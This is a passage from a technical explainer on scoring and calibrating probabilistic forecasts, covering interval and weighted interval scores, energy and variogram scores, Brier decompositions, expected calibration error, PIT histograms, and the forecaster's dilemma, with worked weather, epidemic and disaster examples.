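At the 50% level, the quantile loss is the absolute error of the median. Averaged over every level from 0 to 1, it equals the CRPS. Some authors leave out the factor of 2, which halves the losses but doesn't change any ranking.

A central prediction interval is a pair of quantiles. An 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. If l and u are the ends of the interval and α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside it, the interval score is

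(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the outcome misses the interval).

The score penalizes every forecast for the width of its interval and adds a second penalty only when the outcome falls outside the interval. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each degree of a miss adds as much to the score as ten degrees of width. The example's 80% interval runs from 17.44°C to 22.56°C. Its width adds 5.13°C and the miss adds 4.37°C, for a score of 9.50°C.

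Gneiting and Raftery tested a seemingly simpler method, which is to check that intervals have the right coverage and then choose the narrowest. They used 100,000 simulated forecasts of a process whose uncertainty changes over time. Each new value is half the current value plus random noise with a standard deviation of |1 + half the current value|. The standard deviation is therefore 1 when the current value is 0, and 5 when it is 8. They compared three ways to produce 95% intervals. The first used the true distribution given the current value, and the second always used the long-run distribution. The third used the current value to make the intervals as narrow as possible on average while still covering 95% of outcomes.

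| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average penalty for misses | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution given the current value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 5.55 | 9.55 |
| Long-run distribution | 95.08% | 5.45 | 10.64 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average | 94.98% | 3.79 | 6.85 | 10.64 |

All three methods had the right average coverage. The third had the narrowest intervals on average, but the first had the best score. Extra width adds more coverage when uncertainty is low, so the third method kept its average width down by making its intervals too wide at calm times and too narrow at volatile ones. When the standard deviation was 5, its "95%" interval had only about a 62% chance of containing the outcome, and above 7.36 the interval shrank to a single point. A user who checked only average coverage and width would have chosen this method.

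### The weighted interval score in epidemics

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions from many research teams. Earlier flu forecasting challenges had asked teams to assign a probability to each of a fixed set of ranges, and scored them with the logarithmic score. That was impractical for COVID-19 because the numbers varied so much between places and over time. The Hub instead asked each team for a median and 11 central intervals, from 10% to 98%, which together make 23 quantiles.

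Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to combine these into a weighted interval score (WIS). With K intervals and median m,

WIS = [½|y − m| + the sum of (αₖ/2) × (interval score of interval k)] ÷ (K + ½).

The weights make the WIS equal to the average of the 23 quantile losses, so it is close to the CRPS. It puts slightly more weight on the tails because the Hub's levels are closer together there. Its units are deaths or admissions. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of disease forecasting from wastewater, calls it the field's de facto standard.

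A logarithmic score would have required guesses about what each team believed beyond its widest interval. Those guesses would have often affected the scores, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 98% intervals miss 2% of outcomes, or about one a week across 50 states.

The WIS also shows why one forecaster beat another, because it splits into the width of the intervals, a penalty for predicting too little and a penalty for predicting too much. Bracher and colleagues compared two flu models, KCDE and SARIMA, over the 2016/17 season. KCDE had the better WIS, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35, even though SARIMA's coverage was closer to 80% for the 80% intervals. SARIMA's contained 88% of outcomes, while KCDE's contained all of them. The two models' intervals were about equally wide on average, but SARIMA had larger penalties for its misses.

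Large states and severe weeks dominate an average WIS because their errors are larger in absolute terms. Bracher and colleagues defend this, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should score worse than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. This weighting suits a national agency, but a health officer in a small state should look at that state's scores separately.

### Several quantities at once

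Decisions often depend on how several quantities vary together. If each of two nights has a 10% chance of frost, the chance of frost on both could be anything from 0% to 10%. It is 1% if the nights are independent and 10% if they always freeze together. A gardener with only enough heating fuel for one night needs to know the chance of frost on both, but scoring each night separately gives the same scores to forecasts that differ only in that chance.

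The energy score extends the CRPS to such cases. It treats the set of quantities as a point in space, with one dimension for each, and replaces the absolute differences with straight-line distances:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖.

It is strictly proper and works for ensembles, with the same fair correction. Its units make sense only if all the quantities share a scale. Otherwise a pressure in pascals would far outweigh a temperature in degrees. To put the quantities on a common scale, *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026) subtracts each quantity's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed only from data before the forecast.

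Critics usually object that the energy score changes little when a forecast gets the dependence between quantities wrong. Pinson and Tastu (2013) raised this objection in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score* after a simulation with pairs of normal variables. In an example that Ziel and Berk (2019) discuss in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, the true correlation between two quantities is −0.8 and the forecast correlation is 0.3. The forecast correlation has the wrong sign, but the forecast's expected score is only about 5% worse than that of a perfect forecast.

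Ziel and Berk reply that a small percentage change can still be easy to detect, depending on how large the difference between two forecasters' average scores is compared with its random variation from case to case. In a statistical test of such differences, they found that the energy score detected wrong dependence about as well as other scores did. The CRPS is also less sensitive than one might expect. In the temperature example, stating a standard deviation of 3°C instead of 2°C raises the long-run average by only 5%. The reply is persuasive when there are many cases, but with a few dozen, random variation can easily hide a 5% difference.

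A common supplement is the variogram score. For each pair of quantities, it compares the observed difference with the difference the forecast led one to expect:

VS = the sum over pairs of wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²,

where the weights wᵢⱼ set the importance of each pair and p is usually 0.5. It responds more strongly to wrong correlations but is not strictly proper. Since it uses only differences, a forecast that is ten degrees too warm everywhere gets the same score as one without that error. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) adds that it loses sensitivity when many of the quantities are nearly unrelated, and reduces the problem by giving more weight to weather stations that are close together.

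The energy score and the variogram score can rank models differently. *FaCoDiff* (2026) tests a forecasting model of that name on nine datasets. On two of them, London and Taxi, FaCoDiff had the best variogram score, while another model, NsDiff, had the best energy score. Ziel and Berk propose scoring the dependence between quantities separately from the individual quantities and multiplying the two results. In their simulations, the combined score distinguished right from wrong dependence very clearly. It is strictly proper if both parts are strictly proper and the quantities are continuous.

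## What is calibration, and how is it measured?

Calibration is easy to check when a forecaster uses only a few probabilities. It is harder to check for most AI systems, because they may give 31.4% to one case and 31.7% to the next and never use either number again. Forecasts of quantities need a different kind of check, because each forecast is a whole probability distribution.

### Reliability diagrams

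A reliability diagram is a graph with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. Points fall below the diagonal when the stated probabilities were too high and above it when they were too low.

Suppose a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance on 50 days, and it rains on 35 of them (70%). On another 50 days, the forecaster gives rain a 20% chance, and it rains on 15 of them (30%). On a plot of observed frequency against forecast probability, the point at 80% is below the diagonal and the point at 20% is above it. This forecaster is overconfident, because its probabilities are too close to 0% and 100%.

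When nearly every forecast is a different number, researchers usually sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot one point for each bin. The plot can depend heavily on the choice of bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The three diagrams look very different, and the one with ten bins has a sharp spike near 25% because one bin contains too few forecasts.

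### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 Murphy showed that the average Brier score is the result of three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate them, group the n forecasts by stated probability. Let nⱼ be the number of forecasts of pⱼ, let oⱼ be the share of those events that happened, and let ō be the share of all events that happened. Then

- reliability is the sum of (nⱼ/n)(pⱼ − oⱼ)²,
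- resolution is the sum of (nⱼ/n)(oⱼ − ō)², and
- uncertainty is ō(1 − ō).

In the rain example, each group contains half the forecasts, and it rained on half of all days. Each stated probability was 0.1 away from the observed frequency in its group, so reliability is 0.1² = 0.01. The observed frequencies, 0.7 and 0.3, were each 0.2 away from the overall frequency of 0.5, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The Brier score is therefore 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22.

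A low reliability term is good, despite its name, because it is the penalty for miscalibration. The forecaster could have avoided this penalty by saying 70% and 30%, for a score of 0.21. Resolution is the reward for telling wet days from dry ones. Uncertainty is the score of a base-rate forecast, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events. A base-rate forecaster who said 50% every day would have no miscalibration penalty and no resolution, and would score 0.25. The overconfident forecaster does better because resolution lowers its score by 0.04 and miscalibration raises it by only 0.01.

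Some of that 0.01 may be due to chance. Even if the true probabilities were exactly 80% and 20%, the observed frequencies in two groups of 50 days would vary randomly around them, and the reliability term would average 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 ≈ 0.003. A value about three times as large suggests overconfidence, but 100 days are too few to be sure.

### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across the bins, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. In the rain example both gaps are 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. Squaring the gaps before averaging them gives Murphy's reliability term.

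Like that term, ECE ignores resolution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a model that always predicts the base rate has an ECE of zero. Anyone choosing a rain forecaster by ECE would pick the one who says 50% every day, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25, over the one with an ECE of 0.10 and a better Brier score of 0.22.

ECE is also a poor measure of calibration itself, because errors can cancel within a bin. Suppose half the forecasts in the 60–70% bin are 62%, for events that happen 72% of the time, and the other half are 68%, for events that happen 58% of the time. The average forecast and the overall frequency are both 65%, so the bin shows no error, although every forecast is ten percentage points off. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that for any set of bins, typical errors of at least 49 percentage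 points can cancel completely. Their proof uses contrived cases, but they also found the problem in an image classifier tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With 15 bins, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large.

Narrower bins leave less room for errors to cancel, but each bin contains fewer cases, so its observed frequency is noisier. ECE counts a gap in either direction as an error, so noise in different bins adds up instead of canceling. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculated the effect for a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With K bins and n cases, the average squared gap is about K/(6n). With 10 bins and 100 cases, that is 0.017, or a typical gap of 13 percentage points. With 10,000 cases,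 the typical gap is 1.3 points with 10 bins and 4 points with 100 bins.

More data does not fully solve the problem. Chatterjee and Barber prove, adapting earlier work, that no method can accurately estimate the calibration error of every possible forecaster, however many cases it uses. The true frequencies might vary too finely between one stated probability and the next for any sample to reveal, so in practice one has to assume that they change fairly smoothly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends the calibration part of the Brier score as a measure that needs no bins, but if all the forecasts are different, someone still has to estimate the frequency that goes with each.

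Chatterjee and Barber's method sorts the cases by stated probability and subtracts each forecast from its outcome. It then multiplies each difference by the next one in the list and averages the products. If the forecaster is calibrated, the differences are independent and average zero, so the products also average zero. If forecasts near 80% are consistently too high, neighbouring differences tend to have the same sign and the average product is positive. On average, the method does not overstate the squared calibration error.

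Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate calibration error by fitting a correction to some of the forecasts and measuring how much it improves the others, since a calibrated forecaster leaves nothing to correct. They tested this by simulating new outcomes for the predictions of 176 real yes-or-no classifiers, so that they knew the true calibration error. Most methods that fitted a correction and measured the error on the same cases overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while versions of Berta and colleagues' method did so in only 13% to 34%. Their method tends to underestimate the error, because an imperfect correction finds only part of it. The recommended version typically found 84%. For a high-stakes model, it would make sense to report one estimate that tends to be too high and one that tends to be too low, as a rough range.

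### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid choosing bins by making one assumption, which is that events with higher stated probabilities do not happen less often. Their method, isotonic regression, works as follows:

1. Sort the cases by stated probability and write down each outcome as 1 or 0.
2. Wherever a value is followed by a lower one, put the two in a group and replace both with the group's average.
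3. Repeat, merging whole groups where necessary, until the values never fall.

Suppose the forecasts are 10%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 90%, and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The outcomes fall only between the second and third cases, so we replace both with their average, 0.5. The corrected forecasts are then 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Five cases are far too few for a reliable correction, but the steps are the same for five thousand. Cases with the same corrected forecast form a bin, and no other non-decreasing correction gets a better average score on these cases under any proper scoring rule.

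The reliability diagram then plots the corrected probabilities against the original ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the method to rain forecasts for Niamey from ECMWF's 52-member ensemble, covering 86 days in 2016. It rained 12.5% of the time when the forecast chance of rain was between 17% and 38%, and 48% of the time when the forecast chance was between 40% and 81%.

The correction also gives a new version of Murphy's split that works for any proper score. The average score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Miscalibration is how much the correction improves the average score, and discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts score than a constant forecast of the base rate. For the Brier score, the terms equal Murphy's whenever the observed frequencies already rise with the stated probabilities, as they do in the rain example.

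| Forecast for Niamey | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Climatological reference | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| ECMWF ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Statistical model using past data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The raw ensemble scored worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, which would have scored 0.244. But the ensemble discriminated between wet and dry days better than the climatological reference did. Its main problem was calibration, which is usually easier to fix than a lack of information.

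The method uses the same outcomes to fit its correction and to evaluate the forecasts, so it tends to overstate both miscalibration and discrimination, especially with only 86 days of data. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add bands that show how far a calibrated forecaster's diagram might stray from the diagonal by chance. They draw the bands by repeatedly simulating outcomes from the stated probabilities and recalculating the diagram. The bands assume the cases are independent, so they may be too narrow for weather that persists for days.

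### More than two possible answers

A classifier that chooses among many classes gives a probability to each. The usual calibration test compares only the probability of its top answer with how often that answer is right. This reduces the problem to a yes-or-no one but ignores the other probabilities. Kumar and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of something else. The usual test would check only the 50%, but the patient also has good reason to care whether the 10% is right.

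A stricter test checks each class separately. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) applies Murphy's split to each class to show which classes have the worst probabilities. The strictest test checks the whole distribution by requiring that, among patients given the same set of probabilities, each condition occurs as often as stated.

A forecaster can pass both of the weaker tests and fail this one. Suppose there are three conditions, A, B and C, and the system gives each of these three forecasts equally often:

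| Forecast for A, B and C | What patients turn out to have |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 50%, 40% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

The top answer always has a stated probability of 50% and is right half the time. The forecasts for each condition are also calibrated when checked separately. For example, B has a stated probability of 25% in the top and bottom rows, where it occurs in 40% and 10% of patients respectively, an average of 25%. But a doctor who sees the top row's forecast and treats B and C as equally likely will be badly wrong.

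Checking whole distributions takes far more data. If a system rounds its probabilities to the nearest 10%, it can give 66 different forecasts for three classes and 92,378 for ten, so binning quickly becomes useless as the number of classes grows. Berta and colleagues tested their method on 168 classifiers with 3 to 26 classes. It was the most accurate of the five methods they compared, but typically found only about 72% of the error. A low calibration error for a classifier with many classes is therefore hard to interpret unless its developers say which kind of calibration they measured.

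### The histogram test for quantities

The standard check for a forecast of a quantity is the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast probability of a value at or below the actual outcome. In the earlier temperature example, with a mean of 20°C, a standard deviation of 2°C and an outcome of 23°C, the PIT is 0.93. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of outcomes should have a PIT below 0.1, another tenth should have one between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. A histogram of many PIT values should therefore be flat.

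Departures from flatness help to identify the problem:

- A U shape means that too many outcomes fall in the tails, usually because the forecasts are too narrow.
- A hump in the middle means that the forecasts are too wide.
- A slope means that the forecasts are biased. If they are too high, outcomes tend to fall in the lower part of the forecast distribution, so the bars on the left are tallest.

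These readings are not certain. Forecasts that are too warm on half the days and too cold on the other half also produce a U shape, even if their stated spread is right.

For an ensemble, forecasters count how many members are below the outcome. Fifty members divide the possible values into 51 slots, and the outcome should fall in each slot equally often, so it should be outside the members' range about 4% of the time. If a forecast gives a positive probability to a single value, forecasters have to add randomness to the probability integral transform (PIT). For example, when a forecast gives a 60% chance of no rain and none falls, the PIT is a random number between 0 and 0.6.

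The histogram shows the coverage of every central interval at once. With 20 bars, the share of outcomes in the middle 18 is the coverage of the 90% interval, and the share in the middle 10 is the coverage of the 50% interval. This is useful because a forecaster can have the right coverage at one level and not at another. Gneiting and colleagues tested 5,136 forecasts of wind speed at the Stateline wind farm. The 90% intervals from one common statistical model contained 90.4% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6%.

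### Three kinds of calibration

Gneiting and colleagues distinguished three ways in which forecasts of a quantity can agree with reality on average. Suppose outcome t comes from a distribution Gₜ and the forecast is Fₜ. As before, F(x) is the probability of a value of x or lower, and F⁻¹(p) is the quantile at level p.

**Probabilistic calibration** means that Gₜ(Fₜ⁻¹(p)) averages p over many occasions, for every p. Outcomes then fall below the stated 10% quantile 10% of the time, and likewise for every other quantile. A flat PIT histogram indicates this property.

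**Marginal calibration** means that Fₜ(x) and Gₜ(x) have the same long-run average for every x. If the forecast probability of frost averages 12%, frost should occur on 12% of nights. Evaluators can check this by comparing the average forecast distribution with the distribution of observed outcomes.

**Exceedance calibration** means that Gₜ⁻¹(Fₜ(x)) averages x for every x, where Fₜ is the forecast distribution and Gₜ is the true one. For example, each night's forecast gives some probability to temperatures of 0°C or lower, and there is a temperature that really has that probability of not being exceeded. Over many nights, those temperatures should average 0°C. Nobody can observe Gₜ, and Gneiting and colleagues found no obvious way to test this property with data.

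A forecaster can have any combination of probabilistic, exceedance and marginal calibration. Suppose each day's temperature, measured relative to the average, comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, where μ varies from day to day around zero. A forecaster that always gets the sign of μ wrong predicts cold on warm days and vice versa. It is still marginally calibrated, because its errors balance over the year, and it is also exceedance calibrated. Only the PIT histogram, which tests probabilistic calibration, shows the error.

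Researchers have since looked for stronger conditions, and *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) treats auto-calibration as the strongest. A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, whenever they issue a particular distribution, the outcomes follow it. This is the same as ordinary calibration for yes-or-no events. For quantities, it implies both probabilistic and marginal calibration, but a forecast can have both without being auto-calibrated. In one of the paper's examples, an outcome happens 80% of the time when the forecast gives it a 50% probability.

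Auto-calibration is hard to test, because a forecaster may never issue exactly the same distribution twice. Threshold calibration is easier to test. It requires that, for any threshold, outcomes fall below the threshold as often as the forecasts predict. If the threshold is freezing point, for example, frost should occur on 10% of the nights given a 10% chance of frost. A reliability diagram for that threshold shows whether it does.

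### Four forecasters with flat histograms

Gneiting and colleagues' simulation, described earlier for the ideal and base-rate forecasters, included two others that forecast the same 10,000 outcomes.

The "unfocused" forecaster knows μ, the centre of the correct curve, but its forecast is an equal mixture of that curve and the same curve shifted by one unit, up or down at random. The other forecaster, from an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, gives each task at random to one of three students, all of whom know μ. One student's forecasts are half a unit too high, another's are half a unit too low, and the third's have the right centre but a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

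| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | CRPS | Marginally calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | yes |
| Base-rate | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | yes |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 | no |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | no |

All four PIT histograms were essentially flat. The unfocused forecaster's upward and downward mistakes balance exactly, so it is probabilistically calibrated. Hamill's forecaster is not quite calibrated, but the share of outcomes below any stated quantile is within 0.32 percentage points of the right value, a gap that random variation in 10,000 forecasts can easily hide. Its flat histogram hides large errors by the individual students. The 90% intervals of the two biased students contain the outcome about 86% of the time and the third student's about 97%, so their average is close to 90%. Checking each student separately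 would reveal the errors, which is why calibration within subgroups matters.

The unfocused forecaster and Hamill's fail the test for marginal calibration because their forecasts, averaged over all occasions, are more spread out than the outcomes. But the base-rate forecaster passes that test too. It even satisfies auto-calibration, because it always issues the same distribution, which the outcomes follow. Since the ideal and base-rate forecasters are both calibrated, no test of calibration alone can show that the ideal forecaster is better. The CRPS, which also rewards sharpness, ranks the ideal forecaster first and the base-rate forecaster last, even though only the other two have hidden errors.

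### Miscalibration and lost information

Murphy's resolution term shows how much better a forecaster does than the base rate, but not how much better it could have done. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, answer this by splitting the average of any proper score differently:

score = miscalibration + lost information + remaining uncertainty.

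Lost information is the penalty for giving the same probability to cases that a forecaster could have told apart with the available data. Remaining uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by using all of that data perfectly. In Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's example, half the cases have a 90% chance of the event and the other half have a 10% chance, but the model always gives 50%. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score of 0.25 consists of 0.16 lost information and 0.09 remaining uncertainty.

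The overconfident rain forecaster could have a similar problem. Suppose that half the days on which it said 80% had a 90% chance of rain and half had a 50% chance, and that a barometer could have told them apart. Suppose the days on which it said 20% were similarly split between 10% and 50% chances. Its score of 0.22 then consists of 0.01 for miscalibration, 0.04 for lost information and 0.17 for remaining uncertainty, and a reliability diagram would show only the miscalibration.

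Miscalibration and lost information need different remedies. Recalibration changes 80% to 70% on all 50 days, so it can remove the miscalibration but cannot distinguish the days from one another. Distinguishing them requires a model that uses the barometer. When Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recalibrated models in a simulation, miscalibration fell almost to zero and lost information barely changed. Giving a model a second input variable reduced the lost information substantially. Outside a simulation, measuring lost information requires a good estimate of the true probabilities, such as one from a much stronger model. If the stronger model also misses something, the estimate of lost information will be too low.

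Ranking measures have the opposite weakness to ECE, because they don't measure calibration. One of the most common is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Halving every probability leaves the AUC unchanged but can ruin the calibration. A hospital could therefore use a model with a high AUC to decide which patients to see first, but it should check the model's calibration separately before relying on a stated probability of 10%.

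Combining forecasts can make them more informative but less well calibrated. In another of Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's examples, two forecasters each give a probability of either 25% or 75%, and all four combinations are equally common. The event never happens if both say 25%, always happens if both say 75%, and happens half the time if they disagree. Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.188. Their average is miscalibrated, because the event never happens when the average is 25% and always happens when it is 75%. But the average has a Brier score of 0.156, which is better than either forecaster's. Recalibrating the average, so that 25% becomes 0% and 75% becomes 100%, would lower the score to 0.125.

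## Do different scoring rules pick the same winner?

Every strictly proper scoring rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but two such rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose the true chance of rain is 30% every day, and one forecaster always says 12% while another always says 50%. Under the Brier score, the 12% forecast does better, with an expected loss 0.032 higher than a forecast of 30% would have, compared with 0.040 higher for the 50% forecast. Under the logarithmic score, the 50% forecast does better, adding 0.08 to the expected loss, compared with 0.11 for the 12% forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such differences in ranking can remain even with an infinite amount of data.

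Different scoring rules can produce very different rankings. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) cites a 2013 study by Merkle and Steyvers in which the Brier and logarithmic rankings had a correlation of 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

### Scores as averages over decision-makers

The roofer's choice about the cover is what meteorologists call a cost-loss decision. Acting costs C whatever happens, and not acting costs L if the event occurs. If the chance of the event is p, not acting has an expected cost of pL, so acting is cheaper on average when p is greater than C/L. For the roofer, this cost-loss ratio is $200/$2,000, or 10%.

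A wrong forecast harms only the users whose ratio lies between the forecast and the true chance. If the true chance of rain is 30%, a forecast of 8% wrongly leads the roofer to leave the roof open. A forecast of 12% doesn't harm the roofer, who still buys the cover, but it harms users with ratios between 12% and 30%, who fail to act when they should. A forecast of 50% harms users with ratios between 30% and 50%, who take precautions that aren't worth the cost. Which forecast is better overall therefore depends on how much weight each group of users gets.

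In 1989 Mark Schervish showed that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted total of such users' losses. To see how this works, measure money in units of L, so that acting costs c and an unprevented event costs 1. Compared with someone who knew the outcome in advance, a user who fails to act before an event loses an extra 1 − c, and a user who acts for nothing loses an extra c. For a forecast p, users with ratios below p act and the others don't. The score is therefore

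- ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc if the event happens, and
- ∫₀ᵖ c w(c) dc if it doesn't,

where w(c) is the weight on users with ratio c. A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − p)² and p², the Brier score. A weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) gives −ln p and −ln(1 − p), the logarithmic score.

The Brier score thus weights all ratios evenly, as Gneiting and Raftery note, while the logarithmic score puts more weight on ratios near 0 and 1, with about 25 times as much at 1% as at 50%. In the rain example, the logarithmic score puts more weight on the users harmed by the 12% forecast than on those harmed by the 50% forecast, so it gives the 50% forecast the better score. Counting wrong yes-or-no calls puts all the weight on users with a ratio of exactly 50%. If one forecaster is at least as good as another for users at every ratio, no proper rule will rank the first lower.

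### A rare disaster

Suppose a disaster has a true chance of 1% on each occasion. One forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%. A dam operator who can spend $5 million to prevent a $1 billion loss has a cost-loss ratio of 0.5%, so the operator pays for prevention if given the 1% forecast but not the 0.1% forecast. Trusting the lower forecast raises the operator's expected cost from $5 million to $10 million on each occasion.

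The Brier score penalizes this error only slightly. The low forecast scores better by 0.000099 when there is no disaster and worse by 0.0179 when there is one. Weighted by 99% and 1%, these differences give the correct forecaster an average advantage of (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. The difference on a single occasion has a standard deviation of about 0.0018, so it takes about (2 × 0.0018 ÷ 0.000081)², or roughly 2,000, independent forecasts for the advantage to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

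| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecaster's average advantage | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| Forecasts needed to reach two standard errors | about 2,000 | about 1,100 |
| Disasters expected in that time | 20 | 11 |
| Chance that the low forecaster is ahead after 200 forecasts | 40% | 13% |

The logarithmic score needs fewer forecasts, but 1,100 is still far too many for most disasters. At one forecast a year, collecting them would take 1,100 years. Evaluators could cut that to 11 years by pooling 100 similar dams, but only if failures at different dams are independent, and they may not be, because one storm can threaten many dams at once.

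If the disaster has never happened, the record is misleading, because both scores rank the forecaster with the lowest probabilities first, and a forecaster who always said 0% has a perfect score. So a good score over a quiet period is very weak evidence that a low probability was right. Evaluators can score more frequent events, such as smaller floods, but they then have to assume that skill at forecasting small floods carries over to large ones.

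### Should a confident miss have an unlimited penalty?

A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic score, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast afterward. But the worst possible Brier score for a yes-or-no event is 1.

The economist Reinhard Selten, who derived the Brier score from a set of axioms in 1998, objected that the logarithmic score is too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster who said 0.001% has a loss 2.3 higher than one who said 0.01%, although few records are long enough to show which forecast was closer to the true probability. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens gets an infinite loss, so a model with one such miss in a million forecasts has the same average as a model with a thousand such misses. A forecast of 0% also may not reflect certainty, since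 an ensemble gives a raw probability of 0% if none of its 50 runs shows a flood, even if the true chance is 1%.

One argument for the unlimited penalty is that a forecast of 0% implies that no precaution is worth taking, however minor. Similarly, a bettor who divides all their money among the possible outcomes in proportion to a forecast's probabilities loses everything if an outcome given 0% occurs, and has nothing left to bet. There is also a statistical argument. The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities they gave to the observed outcomes. If one of the two is exactly right, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, no test identifies that forecaster more reliably than one based on this ratio.

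For disasters, the second case seems stronger when forecasters choose their probabilities deliberately, because users with very low cost-loss ratios depend on the difference between 1% and 0.1%. It is weaker when zeros come from counting a few dozen runs. One compromise is to announce a minimum probability in advance, such as 0.1%, which caps the loss at 6.9, but the score then can't distinguish between forecasts below the minimum.

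### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasters only on the disasters that occurred rewards alarmism, because a forecaster who expects this does best by predicting a disaster every time. Quiet periods therefore need to be scored too, even though they reveal little about forecasters' skill.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and unpredictable noise, with variance 2/3. The ideal forecaster knew the predictable part, and the base-rate forecaster ignored it. An "extremist" took the ideal forecast and shifted it upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes.

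| Forecaster | Average CRPS, all outcomes | Average CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Base-rate | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist was by far the worst overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Most of those outcomes were high partly because of unpredictable noise, so even the ideal forecasts look too low in hindsight. The logarithmic score produced the same reversal. But when the predictable part was large enough relative to the noise, the ideal forecaster won even on the extreme cases. The dilemma is worst for things that are hard to predict, such as earthquakes and financial crises.

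Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in forecasts of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. For the current quarter, a model whose parameters and volatility could change over time had a better CRPS than a simpler model with fixed ones (0.143 against 0.167). But it seemed worse when scored only on the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation (0.236 against 0.214). On those quarters, all four models in the study even appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes little sense.

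The public often checks forecasts only after a disaster or a shortage. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012 over the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people three years earlier. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a more ordinary case, in which a shop runs out of strawberries by midday and people ask whether anyone had forecast it. A forecaster who habitually exaggerates demand will look good that day, and nobody checks the forecasts for the days when strawberries were left over.

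Selecting cases by the forecast avoids the problem. An evaluator can take every day on which a forecaster gave at least a 20% chance of flooding, including the false alarms, and compare those probabilities with what happened.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

Scoring forecasts only when a disaster happens means multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, which makes the score improper. If the true density is g(y) and the weight is w(y), the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting a density proportional to w(y)g(y), which overstates the probability of the outcomes the evaluator weights most heavily.

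In 2011 Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan proposed putting the weight on the thresholds in the CRPS instead:

twCRPS = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

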